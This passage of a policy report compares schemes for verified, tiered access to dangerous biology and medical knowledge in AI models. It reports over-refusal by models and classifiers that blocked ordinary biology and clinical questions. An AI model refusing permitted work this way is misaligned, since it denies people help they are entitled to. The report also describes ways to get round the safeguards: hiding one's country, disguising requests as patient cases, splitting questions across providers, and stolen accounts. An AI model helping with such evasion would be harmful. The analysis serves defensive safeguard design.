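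Approving the institution also makes each user's access depend on how the others behave. If a student in one laboratory misuses the model, OpenAI has the right to suspend the whole university's access, including that of groups that did nothing wrong. This gives the university a strong reason to supervise its staff, but might also make it reluctant to report a suspicion within 24 hours.

Anthropic offers scientists team subscriptions, for which it verifies the head of the laboratory, who can then add the other researchers. This is fine for discounted access to models that already have safeguards, but if Mythos were offered this way, Anthropic would have checked only one of our laboratory's twelve members. In its security programme, by contrast, Anthropic limits how many people can use the higher tiers.

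A provider could also use different kinds of approval for different levels of risk. It might approve the whole team for ordinary vaccine research for a year, but review the escape experiments, which use live virus, as a separate project and approve them for six months. The team could then change its everyday work without asking for new approval.

Shorter approvals also limit the damage when an institution forgets to remove someone. If people leave at random times and nobody cancels their access, they keep it for an average of six months with yearly renewal and three months with renewal every six months. However, shorter approvals mean more paperwork for the laboratory and more reviews for the provider. The provider would also need a way to identify which project a request belonged to, probably by giving the riskier project its own workspace. A researcher could still ask a question in the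 wrong workspace, so the provider would need classifiers on the ordinary one.

### Researchers who can't get in

Bangladesh has Nipah outbreaks in most years. A laboratory there would have as much use for these models as one in the United States, but it could not have used Mythos 5.1 in September because Anthropic offered the model only to US organisations. The company said it was working with the US government to include more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

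The restriction to US organisations began with the export controls of June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company was still discussing foreign access to Mythos with the government after the controls ended. Anthropic has also developed the life sciences programme with the government, so the delay for foreign biologists may not be entirely the company's choice.

OpenAI has been more open to other countries, at least in biodefence. The laboratory in Bangladesh could apply to Rosalind Biodefense, and OpenAI has given GPT-Rosalind to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine organisation based in Norway. But it offers government access only to selected US and allied partners.

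Keeping researchers out also harms safety. One of the platforms in Anthropic's case studies was hiding requests made by virologists in countries the company doesn't serve. A virologist who uses such a platform still gets answers, and Anthropic loses the chance to find out who she is. But checking a small laboratory on another continent is harder than checking a well-known American university, and a mistake could be very serious.

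It is difficult to judge how fairly either company chooses participants. In September Anthropic said only that it had enrolled its first participants. When OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense, it named several partners, including Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, but did not say how many organisations had applied or been rejected. The named partners are mostly large institutions with long experience of sensitive work, which could easily pass almost any check.

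People without an institution have the fewest options. OpenAI gives vetted access to its general models only to organisations, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* directs "teams whose legitimate work is affected" to the verification programmes. A retired virologist who reviews papers at home has no employer to vouch for her and no one to name as her monitor. She can still ask Fable her questions, but a weaker model will answer many of them.

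## Proposals for matching credentials to dangerous knowledge

OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote rules about which scientists may use their models for which kinds of biology. Researchers outside the companies have proposed more general schemes, but they disagree about whether a scientist's credentials should give access to a single answer, a topic, a piece of software, an account, or the data needed to train a capable model. The Nipah vaccine laboratory is a good test of these schemes because its work could range from studying harmless single proteins to testing how the live virus escapes antibodies.

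### Answers sorted by category

Wybitul proposes controlling access to individual answers. A provider and its expert advisers would sort sensitive knowledge into categories and decide what proof a user needs for each. In an example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to anyone, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an identity check, and information about viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate. The system would classify each answer as the model writes it, check the user's credentials, and either release the answer or tell the user which check to complete. If the classifier was unsure, the provider could log the exchange and review the answer before sending it.

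The argument for checking credentials is that existing safeguards have no trustworthy information about the user. Unlearning removes knowledge for every user, while refusal training and classifiers rely on context that an attacker can invent. An identity document or certificate is harder to fake than a claim in a prompt.

Wybitul points out that verification helps users only when it gives them access to answers the provider currently refuses to give, and that requiring it for questions the provider already answers would restrict access. To estimate how many queries such a restriction could affect, Wybitul imagines a crude system that requires verification for every question about pathogens, and calculates from Anthropic's usage data that it would affect 0.85% of queries. The share would be far higher for a virologist, though she would only have to verify her credentials once.

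Wybitul suggests using the certificates that governments issue for handling dangerous pathogens as credentials. The certificate could be a bigger obstacle than an identity check, which costs less than $2 per user. If the Nipah laboratory works only with single proteins, its staff may not have one, even though they need to know which parts of a surface protein antibodies recognise.

The categories also have to be narrow enough to be useful. Wybitul would split the handling of a dangerous pathogen into obtaining it, growing it, purifying it and using the equipment, and rate each part separately. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent by listing the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves. But Wybitul accepts that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of pieces that harmless work also needs.

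Wybitul suggests using small expert modules to recognise the categories. A virology module would always be available, and the model would activate it whenever it needed virology, whereas in GRAM the provider decides in advance whether the module is on. Software outside the model would detect the activation and stop the answer if the user didn't have permission. An attacker who tricked the model into not activating the module would also lose the knowledge in it. An ordinary classifier doesn't have this advantage, because it is often less capable than the main model and can miss things that the main model can interpret.

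Nobody has built this. The developer would first unlearn the sensitive knowledge, then train a new model to imitate the result while using gradient routing to confine each category to its own module. The GRAM results give some reason to doubt that this would work, because those models kept a fair amount of ability in a domain after the researchers switched off its module. An attacker could presumably use any knowledge that remained outside the module without setting off the alarm.

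### Which topics belong in the middle

Someone still has to decide which knowledge goes in which category. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) attempt this for biology in *BioTIER*. The team, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, had 15 specialists with doctorates write 542 questions, and kept only those that passed three rounds of review. They sorted the questions into three sets.

| Set | Questions | Subjects include | Who should get answers |
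|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | 249 | Immune escape, avoiding DNA-order screening, large-scale production | Nobody, except researchers checking that a model lacks the knowledge |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | General virus engineering, animal models of severe disease | Verified scientists with institutional oversight |
| Related biology | 144 | Immunology, epidemiology, the history of weapons programmes | Everyone |

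Wybitul's example reserves the antibody question described earlier for people with a biosafety certificate. BioTIER would most likely class it as related biology, which is open to everyone, because it is a general question about immunology.

Marshall and colleagues asked 52 models each question ten times, mostly between April and June 2026, without any special access. They counted a response as an answer if it contained the substance of what was requested, even if it was incorrect. Across the two restricted sets, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight Chinese model, to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered over 98% of the harmless questions, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. Its mistakes were mostly on questions near the boundary between harmless and restricted. For example, it refused five of the six harmless questions about how pathogens evolve.

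These scores are little evidence of whether a model could support a middle tier. The researchers combined the two restricted sets because an ordinary user should get neither, so a model can score well by refusing everything in both. With a middle tier, the system would have to answer the 149 questions for a verified scientist while still refusing the other 249. Testing that would require repeating the questions from a verified account, which Marshall and colleagues did not do.

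The results do show that developers disagree about which questions a model should refuse. Only 10 of the 398 restricted questions were consistently refused by all 52 models. Refusal rates also change over time. When the researchers retested four of the models in July, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3%. Gemini still answered almost as many harmless questions as before, which shows that a provider can refuse more dangerous questions without refusing many more harmless ones.

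The middle tier might not help the Nipah laboratory much. BioTIER would withhold from everyone the mutations that help a virus escape immunity, so verification wouldn't help with the escape experiments. Marshall and colleagues also label questions about select agents (pathogens and toxins on official control lists, including Nipah) so that a provider can restrict them even for verified scientists. The label applies to 92 of the 149 middle-tier questions, so a provider that restricted every labeled question would open only 57 to verified scientists.

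### Tools graded by risk

Biologists also use AI tools that are trained on data such as protein sequences and that predict how a molecule will behave or design new ones. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a report for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), proposes four risk levels for these tools. Under this framework, the checks on users depend on the tool's risk level and on whether they download the whole model or send requests to a copy that the developer runs. The report draws on interviews with developers, funders and biosecurity experts.

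| Risk level | Example | To download the model | To use a hosted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will bind to other molecules | No checks | No checks |
| 2, low | General model of proteins or genomes, not tested in the laboratory | Identifiable user with a relevant affiliation | No checks |
| 3, medium | Designs gene-therapy viruses that avoid existing immunity | Also a reason to use the tool | Identifiable user with a relevant affiliation |
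| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and tested against new data on how variants behave | Also a specific project that needs the tool | Also a reason to use the tool |

Hosting lowers the requirement by one step because the developer can watch how people use the tool and keep its safeguards in place.

A tool trained on Nipah genomes and laboratory results would probably be at level 4. To use a hosted copy, the vaccine researchers might have a video call with the developer and point to their publications. To download it, they would also have to show something like a grant document, and the developer might phone a colleague to confirm the project. For risky sequences, companies that make DNA to order often also require a biosafety officer's signature. Carter and Butchello think lighter checks are enough for software because it doesn't supply physical material.

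Many of these tools come from university groups. Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, published by the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, argues that most academic developers couldn't afford the servers and staff to run such a system and aren't equipped to judge which customers to trust. Hosted access can also hinder research, since scientists often need the weights to adapt a model to their own problem. Google DeepMind published its protein model AlphaFold3 without the code, which even the journal's reviewers couldn't examine. Rivera concludes that managed access is not the right control for current tools, mainly because nobody has defined clearly enough which abilities are dangerous.

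*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by an academic at the University of Virginia, adds that promotion committees reward scientists for releasing code and weights openly. Getting committees to value open software took years, and most still wouldn't give credit for a carefully restricted release.

Carter and Butchello partly anticipate the problem of cost. They want funders to pay for computing and for shared platforms that would check users on behalf of many developers. Rivera would use the US Department of Energy's national laboratories for this if future tools need it. The laboratories have the computers and experience with secret work, but one of Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that foreign scientists might not use a platform run by the US government.

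### Pathogen data in five levels

Controls on a tool achieve little if anyone can train a similar one, so *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting the training data. Its five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) would apply only to newly created data.

| Level | Data | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data | None required |
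| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Which animals a virus can infect, how long it survives outside a host, how it avoids tests | Verified identity and physical security keys |
| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease and resist immunity or drugs | Approval of each use, inside a secure computing environment |
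| BDL-4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that spread better, are deadlier or escape immunity better than natural ones | Screening of users in advance, inside a secure computing environment |

In the secure environments, researchers send their code to the data and take away only results that have passed a check. Health researchers already work this way with patient records, for example through the OpenSAFELY system in England. Bloomfield and colleagues would keep the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data inside the environment, so a scientist could build a capable model of the Nipah virus there but couldn't publish it.

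The Nipah laboratory would also produce restricted data, because the results of its escape experiments would belong in the top two levels. The head of the laboratory would have to classify the data before collecting any, and a committee would review the classification.

Evo 2, a model of genomes, provides some evidence that the data matters. Its developers left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data, and the model did badly at predicting which changes such viruses can tolerate. Some of the BDL researchers then trained it further on human viruses, and it became better at predicting which mutations help the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. So filtering works, but people who have the missing data can undo it, as AISI also found with protein models. If the data were hard to get, developers could publish filtered models with less risk.

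The large amount of existing data would remain public, though. The levels also rest on the assumption that models need laboratory measurements to learn what viruses do, and can't predict it from sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences, and say they would have to revise the levels if this approach proves general enough. Controls on new datasets would probably make less difference for chatbots, which learn virology mostly from papers and textbooks.

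Access restrictions could also cause problems during outbreaks, when scientists need to share data within days. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a follow-up by the same University of Virginia academic, addresses this concern. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. That should help once everyone agrees there is an outbreak, but in the first few days of a new disease it may not be clear that the exemption applies.

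### Scientists vouched for by their institutions

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, doubt that software can recognise dangerous biology reliably. Comparing a new design with known pathogens will miss a dangerous one that resembles none of them, and nobody can yet predict well from a sequence whether it would cause disease. They would therefore rely more on knowing the user. They base their proposal on the anti-money-laundering system, in which banks identify their customers (a check called know your customer, or KYC), turn away people on sanctions lists and watch for suspicious payments.

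The proposal has three tiers. In Tier I, a scientist applies through her institution, which confirms her identity, assesses her purpose and vouches for her. The provider decides which institutions to trust and excludes anyone on government sanctions lists or convicted under biological weapons laws. In Tier II, software compares the tool's designs with known pathogens and hazardous functions, and can hold a suspicious design until a person reviews it. If the design resembled a viral protein, a flu vaccine developer would soon get it back, but someone who had said she was studying mitochondria would face more questions. In Tier III, the provider looks for patterns over a longer period, such as repeated flags or a gradual move away from the declared research. A person must review the case before anyone loses access.

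Feldman and colleagues designed this for biological tools, but OpenAI's scheme for its general models already relies on institutions in much the same way.

### How far the banking analogy goes

Vouching should work well against people who have no institution behind them, and it would make some kinds of deception harder. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, refers to five cases disclosed by Anthropic in which users hid their countries while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. Hiding their countries would have been difficult if a known university had had to vouch for each of them, but knowing where they worked wouldn't have revealed what they intended to do. Feldman and colleagues concede that a government that wants a weapon can also set up its own institution, although they note that banks have found ways to trace customers who hide behind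 complicated ownership.

Banks must by law check their own customers, whereas Feldman and colleagues leave most of the vetting to universities, which depend on their scientists for grants and reputation. For this reason, Bloomfield and colleagues think biosecurity rules need a neutral enforcer. In the US select agent programme, which Feldman and colleagues cite as a precedent, institutions decide who may handle the pathogens, but the Justice Department also assesses each person's security risk. The voluntary version of *Know Your Scientist* has no such outside check, though Feldman and colleagues suggest that the government could later vet users of the riskiest models.

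Misuse by insiders is the hardest to prevent. A scientist who really works on flu vaccines will pass the vouching stage, and most of the viral proteins she designs will fit her declared purpose. If she misuses the tool slowly, her activity may never look unusual. Feldman and colleagues say that no access system fully solves this problem.

Stolen accounts are a little easier to catch. A thief gets the access the owner was vetted for, but may log in from an unexpected country or download far more than the owner did. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend watching for both, using physical security keys, and checking for unusual downloads just before someone leaves a job. A patient thief who copied the owner's habits would be much harder to notice.

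This monitoring will produce false alarms. Suppose a provider has 10,000 approved scientists, one of whom is misusing the tool, and its monitoring flags 90% of misusers and 1% of honest users. It will flag about 100 honest scientists, so fewer than one alert in a hundred will point to the misuser. Banks also get many false alarms, but they see enough money laundering to learn which patterns matter. Providers have very few confirmed cases of biological misuse to learn from.

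Someone could also divide a project among several providers so that none of them sees enough to be suspicious. Feldman and colleagues propose a shared list of people and institutions that have lost access for misuse. This would stop a banned user from moving to another company, but it wouldn't help if no company had noticed anything. Banks can share suspicions as well as decisions, and AI providers would probably need to do the same. That would mean sharing information about scientists, most of whom had done nothing wrong.

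Users currently have little need to divide the work among several models. In the BioTIER tests, DeepSeek-V3.1 alone usually answered 379 of the 398 restricted questions, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. The test didn't measure accuracy, so the answers may not have been good. But SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts the best open models only about four months behind the closed ones. People who run open models on their own don't have to pass any check.

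Know-your-customer (KYC) screening is most useful for the strongest hosted models, where it keeps out casual misusers and records who did what. It is much weaker against trusted scientists and governments, who are also the most likely to have the laboratory skills to carry out an attack.

### Researchers outside well-known institutions

These schemes mainly burden people who would struggle to prove they are legitimate. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that the usual evidence favours rich, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. They want flexible criteria, and would accept a reasonable explanation from someone who lacks the standard documents. One of their interviewees wanted a person rather than an automated check to make these decisions. Carter and Butchello also argue that hosted tools can widen access, because a laboratory in Bangladesh may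 lack the computers or programmers to run a large model itself.

This flexibility works well for tools that need light checks. At the higher levels, someone has to spend time learning about an unfamiliar laboratory, and a small developer may find it easier to say no. Wybitul suggests working with regional authorities and offering manual approval in the meantime, but this has the same difficulty.

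Feldman and colleagues are less willing to give access to people working alone. They see little reason for anyone without an institution to use tools that could design a pandemic virus, and point out that most designs are useless without a laboratory to test them. An independent researcher could still ask an institution to sponsor her. The institution would vet and supervise her, and its reputation would suffer if she misused the tool.

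It isn't clear why many institutions would take that risk for an outsider. Feldman and colleagues also say that an institution's refusal to sponsor someone would be a sign of risk. That seems unfair, because a university might refuse a retired virologist who reviews papers at home only because its lawyers are cautious or it has nobody to supervise her. She could then look suspicious because she asked for help. Their suggested signs of a trustworthy institution, such as a biosafety committee and federally funded research, also suit American universities better than a laboratory in Bangladesh.

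AI may increase the number of people these schemes handle worst. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* predicts that AI will bring more hobbyists, new entrants and poorly funded laboratories into work with dangerous materials at the edges of normal oversight. Most will mean no harm, but they will have no biosafety committee to vouch for them.

Bloomfield and colleagues answer these complaints in the most detail. They would guarantee deadlines for decisions and let scientists appeal to an independent body, partly because committees at the US National Institutes of Health have taken months to grant access to human genetic data and scientists have found their decisions hard to challenge. Public money would pay for a secure computing platform that small laboratories could use for a fee. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals to each provider, which is a serious gap if a mistaken entry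 on a shared list could shut a scientist out everywhere.

Even so, Rivera points out that restrictions on data favour large, rich laboratories, which can run their own experiments and don't need anyone else's data. Rivera prefers the system used by All of Us, an American health research programme. A scientist's institution signs an agreement, and she completes training once. She can then start new projects by describing them, without applying again. This system would suit the Nipah laboratory well, but it still excludes anyone whose institution won't sign.

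Some scientists may also be reluctant to identify themselves. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said scientists might fear that their research interests would make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation. Wybitul recognises that linking names to questions creates a risk of surveillance, and recommends clear privacy policies and monitoring methods that reveal as little as possible about individuals.

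### What governments and companies have adopted

No government or company appears to have adopted any of the five proposals as a whole. Wybitul's is closest to what companies now do, since OpenAI and Anthropic verify some users and relax safeguards for them. But neither company has published a list that matches categories of biological knowledge to particular certificates. Several AI companies helped pay for BioTIER, and SecureBio publishes a running record of models' scores on it. Marshall and colleagues say that nobody has systematically deployed verification based on scientists' institutions for AI biosecurity.

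Parts of the NTI framework describe what organisations were already doing. GISAID, a database of virus genomes, requires an institutional email address. Microsoft and IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, set up tiered access to the data and software from a study of how AI-designed proteins can get past DNA screening. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations has committed to putting its own biological tools on a shared platform that would be open to a wide range of users.

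Governments have done more to control access to DNA than to the software that designs it. In 2024, the US government issued guidance for DNA companies to check both orders and customers. Feldman and colleagues present their scheme as the same idea applied one step earlier, at the design stage. They suggest that American funding agencies could make the scheme a condition of grants without a new law.

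More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on some biological data, but according to Bloomfield and colleagues, they endorsed the general idea, and the five levels came later as a way to implement it. The levels would work best with similar rules in other countries and a new Pathogen Data Board, which Congress would have to create. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) contrasted the researchers' campaign with the Trump administration's wish to move fast on AI, including its Genesis Mission, which aims to train AI systems on very large scientific datasets. *Deterrence by Resilience* (August 2026), a Harvard biosecurity report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, still offered only recommendations on governing biological data and AI tools, with an appendix of legislative proposals.

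## Medicine: clinicians, patients and a much larger group to verify

Most of these proposals assume that a few thousand specialists need the restricted knowledge and that an institution can vouch for them. In medicine, millions of people have a legitimate need for it. In an American Medical Association survey cited in Optometry Times' *New version of ChatGPT launches for clinicians* (2026), 72% of physicians said they used AI in clinical practice, up from 48% a year earlier. Patients, medical students and people looking after a sick parent ask many of the same questions but have no licence to show.

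The knowledge at issue in medicine is also much more ordinary than in security. Few people outside security know how to write an exploit, but every doctor learns some toxicology, infectious disease and pharmacology. Parents also need toxicology when a child has just swallowed some tablets.

### What a treatment shares with a hazard

Anthropic's examples of captopril and live vaccines show how close dangerous knowledge can be to the knowledge clinicians need. Captopril lowers blood pressure, as does the snake venom that led to its development, so a model that knew nothing about substances causing dangerously low blood pressure could hardly advise on a captopril overdose. A nurse giving a live vaccine needs to know that it contains a living germ, because that can make it unsafe for someone with a weak immune system, but she doesn't need to know how to grow the germ.

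In both examples, the most hazardous knowledge is about developing or making the product, while clinicians need to know what it does to a patient. These two kinds of knowledge overlap, but they are distinct enough to draw a boundary between them. In August 2026, Anthropic moved its biology classifier closer to such a boundary.

### The August change to Fable's classifier

Anthropic blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons on earlier models, but it blocked far more on Fable 5. It gave two reasons in its June announcement: well-funded attackers might want help with risky research, and the models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. They beat specialised protein models without any training for the task, and the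 same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

Interpreting a blood test does not require that ability, but the launch classifier blocked most requests of both kinds. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that the overblocking became a running joke, and quotes one observer as saying that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

The fallback to a weaker model probably reduced answer quality more for doctors than for patients. HealthBench Professional tests clinical work such as consultations and documentation. Fable 5 scored 66.0% on it and Opus 4.8, the fallback at the time, scored 56.9%, according to Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5*. The gap was much smaller on the general HealthBench test, where jc-aiwiki lists scores of 62.7 and 59.3. If Fable's safeguards were on during these tests, some of its answers may have come from Opus, in which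 case the real gaps would be larger.

To fix the classifier, Anthropic rewrote its "constitution", the written rules for what to block and allow. The new rules set out harmless uses in detail, and experts inside and outside the company commented on them. Anthropic then used the rules to create new training examples, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research.

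Anthropic describes biology requests as a spectrum from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with dual-use requests in between. The classifier blocks everything past a certain point. Anthropic deliberately sets that point slightly inside the harmless range, so the classifier also blocks some requests that are very likely harmless. This extra blocked range is a safety margin, which may catch a dangerous request that looks somewhat more innocent than it is.

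At launch, the margin covered most of ordinary biology. Anthropic could have narrowed it by raising the classifier's threshold, but the old classifier would then have missed more of the dangerous requests. The company says the retrained classifier is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, which would let it narrow the margin with less risk.

| Request | At launch in June | Since August |
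|---|---|---|
| Interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms | Mostly the weaker model | Usually Fable |
| Learning biology for a course | Mostly the weaker model | Usually Fable |
| Clinical tasks for health professionals | Mostly the weaker model | Fable more often |
| Very likely harmless, but close to dual-use work | The weaker model | Sometimes still the weaker model |
| Virology, toxicology, drug and molecular design | The weaker model | Mostly the weaker model |

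Anthropic measured an 85% fall in biology-related fallbacks, which leaves about 15 for every 100 before the change. This is an average, so someone who asks only about symptoms may never see a fallback again, while a toxicologist may see nearly as many as before. Anthropic hasn't published the share of dangerous requests that the new classifier misses, so outsiders can't tell whether the change made the model less safe.

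According to Anthropic's help page, the company updated its own apps and developer platform on August 6, and the versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft were to follow. Clinicians at a hospital using one of those versions would have had the old classifier for longer.

Toxicology is the most awkward subject on the list because it overlaps with clinical work such as treating a poisoned patient. Anthropic says it now supports more clinical work, but it hasn't published how it distinguishes such treatment from toxicology.

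### Removing medicine from the weights

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* shows how a model behaves when its weights lack medical knowledge. The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, with at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring. They filtered medical text out of the training data and tried to keep biology text.

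The largest filtered models scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. They did slightly worse than the unfiltered model at biology if the researchers had filtered individual tokens, and about as well at other subjects. The researchers also asked the kind of health questions people commonly type into search engines, and another language model graded the answers. On correctness, the token-filtered models scored at most a tenth as high as the unfiltered one. One answer called bone cysts "a type of bacteria". Another said, fluently but wrongly, that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease, which a worried patient might well believe.

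Refusal training could help with this. After the researchers trained the models to decline health questions, the best token-filtered model declined them twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary requests. The model trained with whole medical documents removed declined ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

These experiments deliberately targeted medicine, so they don't show how much clinical knowledge a model would lose if a developer removed only material related to weapons. There is reason to expect some loss, because most of the documents that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out of the final stage of training were scientific papers, often on biomedicine, public health and virology. Lee and colleagues' unlearned model also became worse at ordinary virology.

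General test scores can't show whether removing dangerous knowledge also harms a model's medical ability. Six of the 57 subjects in MMLU are medical. If every subject counts equally, a model that lost ten points in each of those six and nothing elsewhere would see its average fall by only about one point. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter lowered the average by 1.7 points, which could include a serious loss in medicine or hardly any. Nobody appears to have tested a filtered or unlearned model on realistic clinical work, such as the tasks in HealthBench Professional.

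Filtering may also be too crude for a subject with as many branches as medicine. The filtered models could tell medical text from other text nearly as well as an unfiltered model, but they struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A developer who had removed both would find it hard to train the model to treat them differently.

The researchers suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. They think a developer could train the missing material back in fairly cheaply, though it would still be expensive for an attacker. Restoring an unlearned model took about 13 times less medical text than restoring their most robust filtered model. The suggestion is reasonable for specialised virology, but if the filter also removed much clinical knowledge, patients would be left with the worse model because they have no credential that would qualify them as trusted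 users.

### What a medical licence proves

AI companies already verify that some users in the United States are clinicians. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* describes a free version of ChatGPT for physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists. Applicants need a National Provider Identifier (NPI), a number for American healthcare providers, and a licence that an outside verification company can confirm. OpenEvidence, an AI tool for searching medical literature, also gives free accounts to people with an NPI, according to Mayo Clinic Library's *Does the Library subscribe to Open Evidence?*. IPHoster Wiki's *OpenEvidence* says the service also checks the Drug Enforcement Administration's register, which covers people who may prescribe controlled drugs.

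Neither company seems to use these checks to decide who may have dangerous knowledge. OpenAI gives verified clinicians medical search with citations, help with paperwork and credits towards continuing education, but its list of benefits doesn't include looser biology safeguards.

An NPI is weak proof of identity because anyone can look up a doctor's number in the public register by name and state. OpenAI's licence check adds real protection only if the verification company also confirms that the applicant is the doctor on the licence. Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025) reports a lawsuit in which OpenEvidence accused a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, of impersonating a medical provider in Florida to get into its system. OpenEvidence dropped the case in October 2025 after another company bought Pathway, as Bloomberg Law later reported,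 so the accusation remains unproven.

Even with a perfect identity check, a provider would know only that someone has trained and may practise. It wouldn't know whether there is a patient, or why a dermatologist suddenly wants to know about nerve agents. She may be preparing for a disaster exercise. Monitoring would also be harder than in a laboratory, where a provider can compare requests with the project it approved. A family doctor has no such project, and her questions change with every patient.

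The size of the group also makes stolen accounts a bigger problem. If attackers stole one login in 10,000 each year, a programme with 10,000 scientists would have one stolen account a year, while one with five million clinicians would have 500.

### Trainees, other countries and emergencies

A scheme based on licences also shuts out many people who work in healthcare. Licensed practical nurses in the United States often have no NPI, because their jobs don't involve billing. OpenEvidence accepts medical students, but OpenAI's list of professions doesn't include them. UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* quotes Michelle Kraft, a medical librarian who couldn't use OpenEvidence without an NPI, although her job includes judging the quality of medical sources.

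Outside the United States, a good register of doctors may not be enough to give clinicians access. Britain publishes one, but OpenEvidence's terms exclude users in the UK and the EU, according to *OpenEvidence outside the US* (2026), published by its competitor iatroX. OpenAI so far accepts only clinicians in the United States. Blockchain News reports that OpenAI plans to start abroad with pilots through the Better Evidence Network, depending on local regulations.

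Where a country has no searchable register, the provider would have to ask a hospital or health ministry to confirm each clinician's credentials. That might work for staff at a large teaching hospital, but a clinician running a rural clinic alone would probably wait longest and may have no specialist to ask instead.

Doctors can't wait for verification in an emergency. A doctor covering a night shift at an unfamiliar hospital may be using a shared computer without access to a verified account. A fallback is much better for her than a refusal, because it gives her an answer immediately. Some hospital record systems let doctors override a restriction in an emergency and explain why later. An AI provider could do the same, but a later review can't undo the release of dangerous instructions. It would be safer to leave emergency treatment out of the restricted category, so that the answer to a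 question about an antidote never depends on who is asking.

### Leaving clinical knowledge open

The same reasoning applies to most of clinical medicine. Patients can't prove their need, many clinicians would wrongly fail a licence check, and textbooks already contain most of the answers. Providers could instead restrict research-level work, such as altering a virus or designing a toxin, and verify the few people who need it by checking with their institutions. Anthropic is already close to this. Anyone can ask Fable about symptoms, while organisations in biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

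The strongest objection is that an attacker can present a dangerous request as a clinical one. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors already disguise harmful tasks as ordinary research, and inventing a patient is just as easy as inventing a research project. Someone could describe a fictional case and ask how soon symptoms would appear or which treatments would fail, in the same words a doctor might use.

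A clinical story shouldn't help an attacker much, though. Treating an infection doesn't require instructions for growing the pathogen in quantity or making it spread better, so a classifier can block those instructions whatever reason the user gives. The story is more useful for questions close to the line between allowed and blocked content. For example, doctors need to know which drugs no longer work against an infection, and an attacker could move from that question to how the resistance arises. An attacker could also spread many such questions across separate conversations, and the provider would have to notice the pattern in its logs.

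Checking licences wouldn't remove this weakness and could make it worse. If a provider relaxed its safeguards for verified doctors, someone who stole a doctor's login could invent a patient and pose very convincingly as a clinician. The stolen login gives the thief no extra access if clinical knowledge is open to everyone and research access requires a separate approval.

How well this works depends on how often the classifier lets a disguised request through. SecureBio could help measure that by rewriting BioTIER's restricted questions as questions about patients and seeing how many more Fable answers. Marshall and colleagues did their published testing before the August change, and nobody seems to have published a test of this kind since.

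## The designs compared on cost, protection and failure

If clinical knowledge stayed open, most doctors and patients would not need vetting, but a provider would still have to restrict help with research-level virology and writing software exploits. The table compares five designs for a provider that runs its own models. In every row except the last, the public gets a model without knowledge of the dangerous subject.

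| Design | If outer safeguards on the public model fail | If someone steals the weights | Training and serving | Granting and revoking access | Privacy | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model plus restricted documents | Little to find, but attackers can paste in papers | Same, unless the thief also gets the documents | One training run, one model | Account setting; new documents any day | Provider sees which papers vetted users open | Filtering in use for some open-weight models; restricted documents only proposed |
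| Separate variant | Little to find | Full knowledge only in the professionals' copy | Up to one run and one deployment per profile | Account setting; a new subject needs a new model | Detailed logs mainly for vetted users | Variants in use, but with the knowledge still in the public model |
| Removable module | Less to find | Full knowledge if the thief gets the modules | One run, one slightly larger model | Account setting; a new subject needs a new pretraining run | Detailed logs mainly for vetted users | Tested in small models |
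| Gated adapter | Little to find | Full knowledge if the thief gets the small adapter file | One run plus adapters, one model | Account setting; a new subject needs a new adapter | Detailed logs mainly for vetted users | Tested, mostly on company data |
| Shared weights, safeguards by user | Nearly everything | Everything | One run, one model, plus classifiers | Account setting; new safeguards within weeks | Logs and classifiers for everybody | In use |

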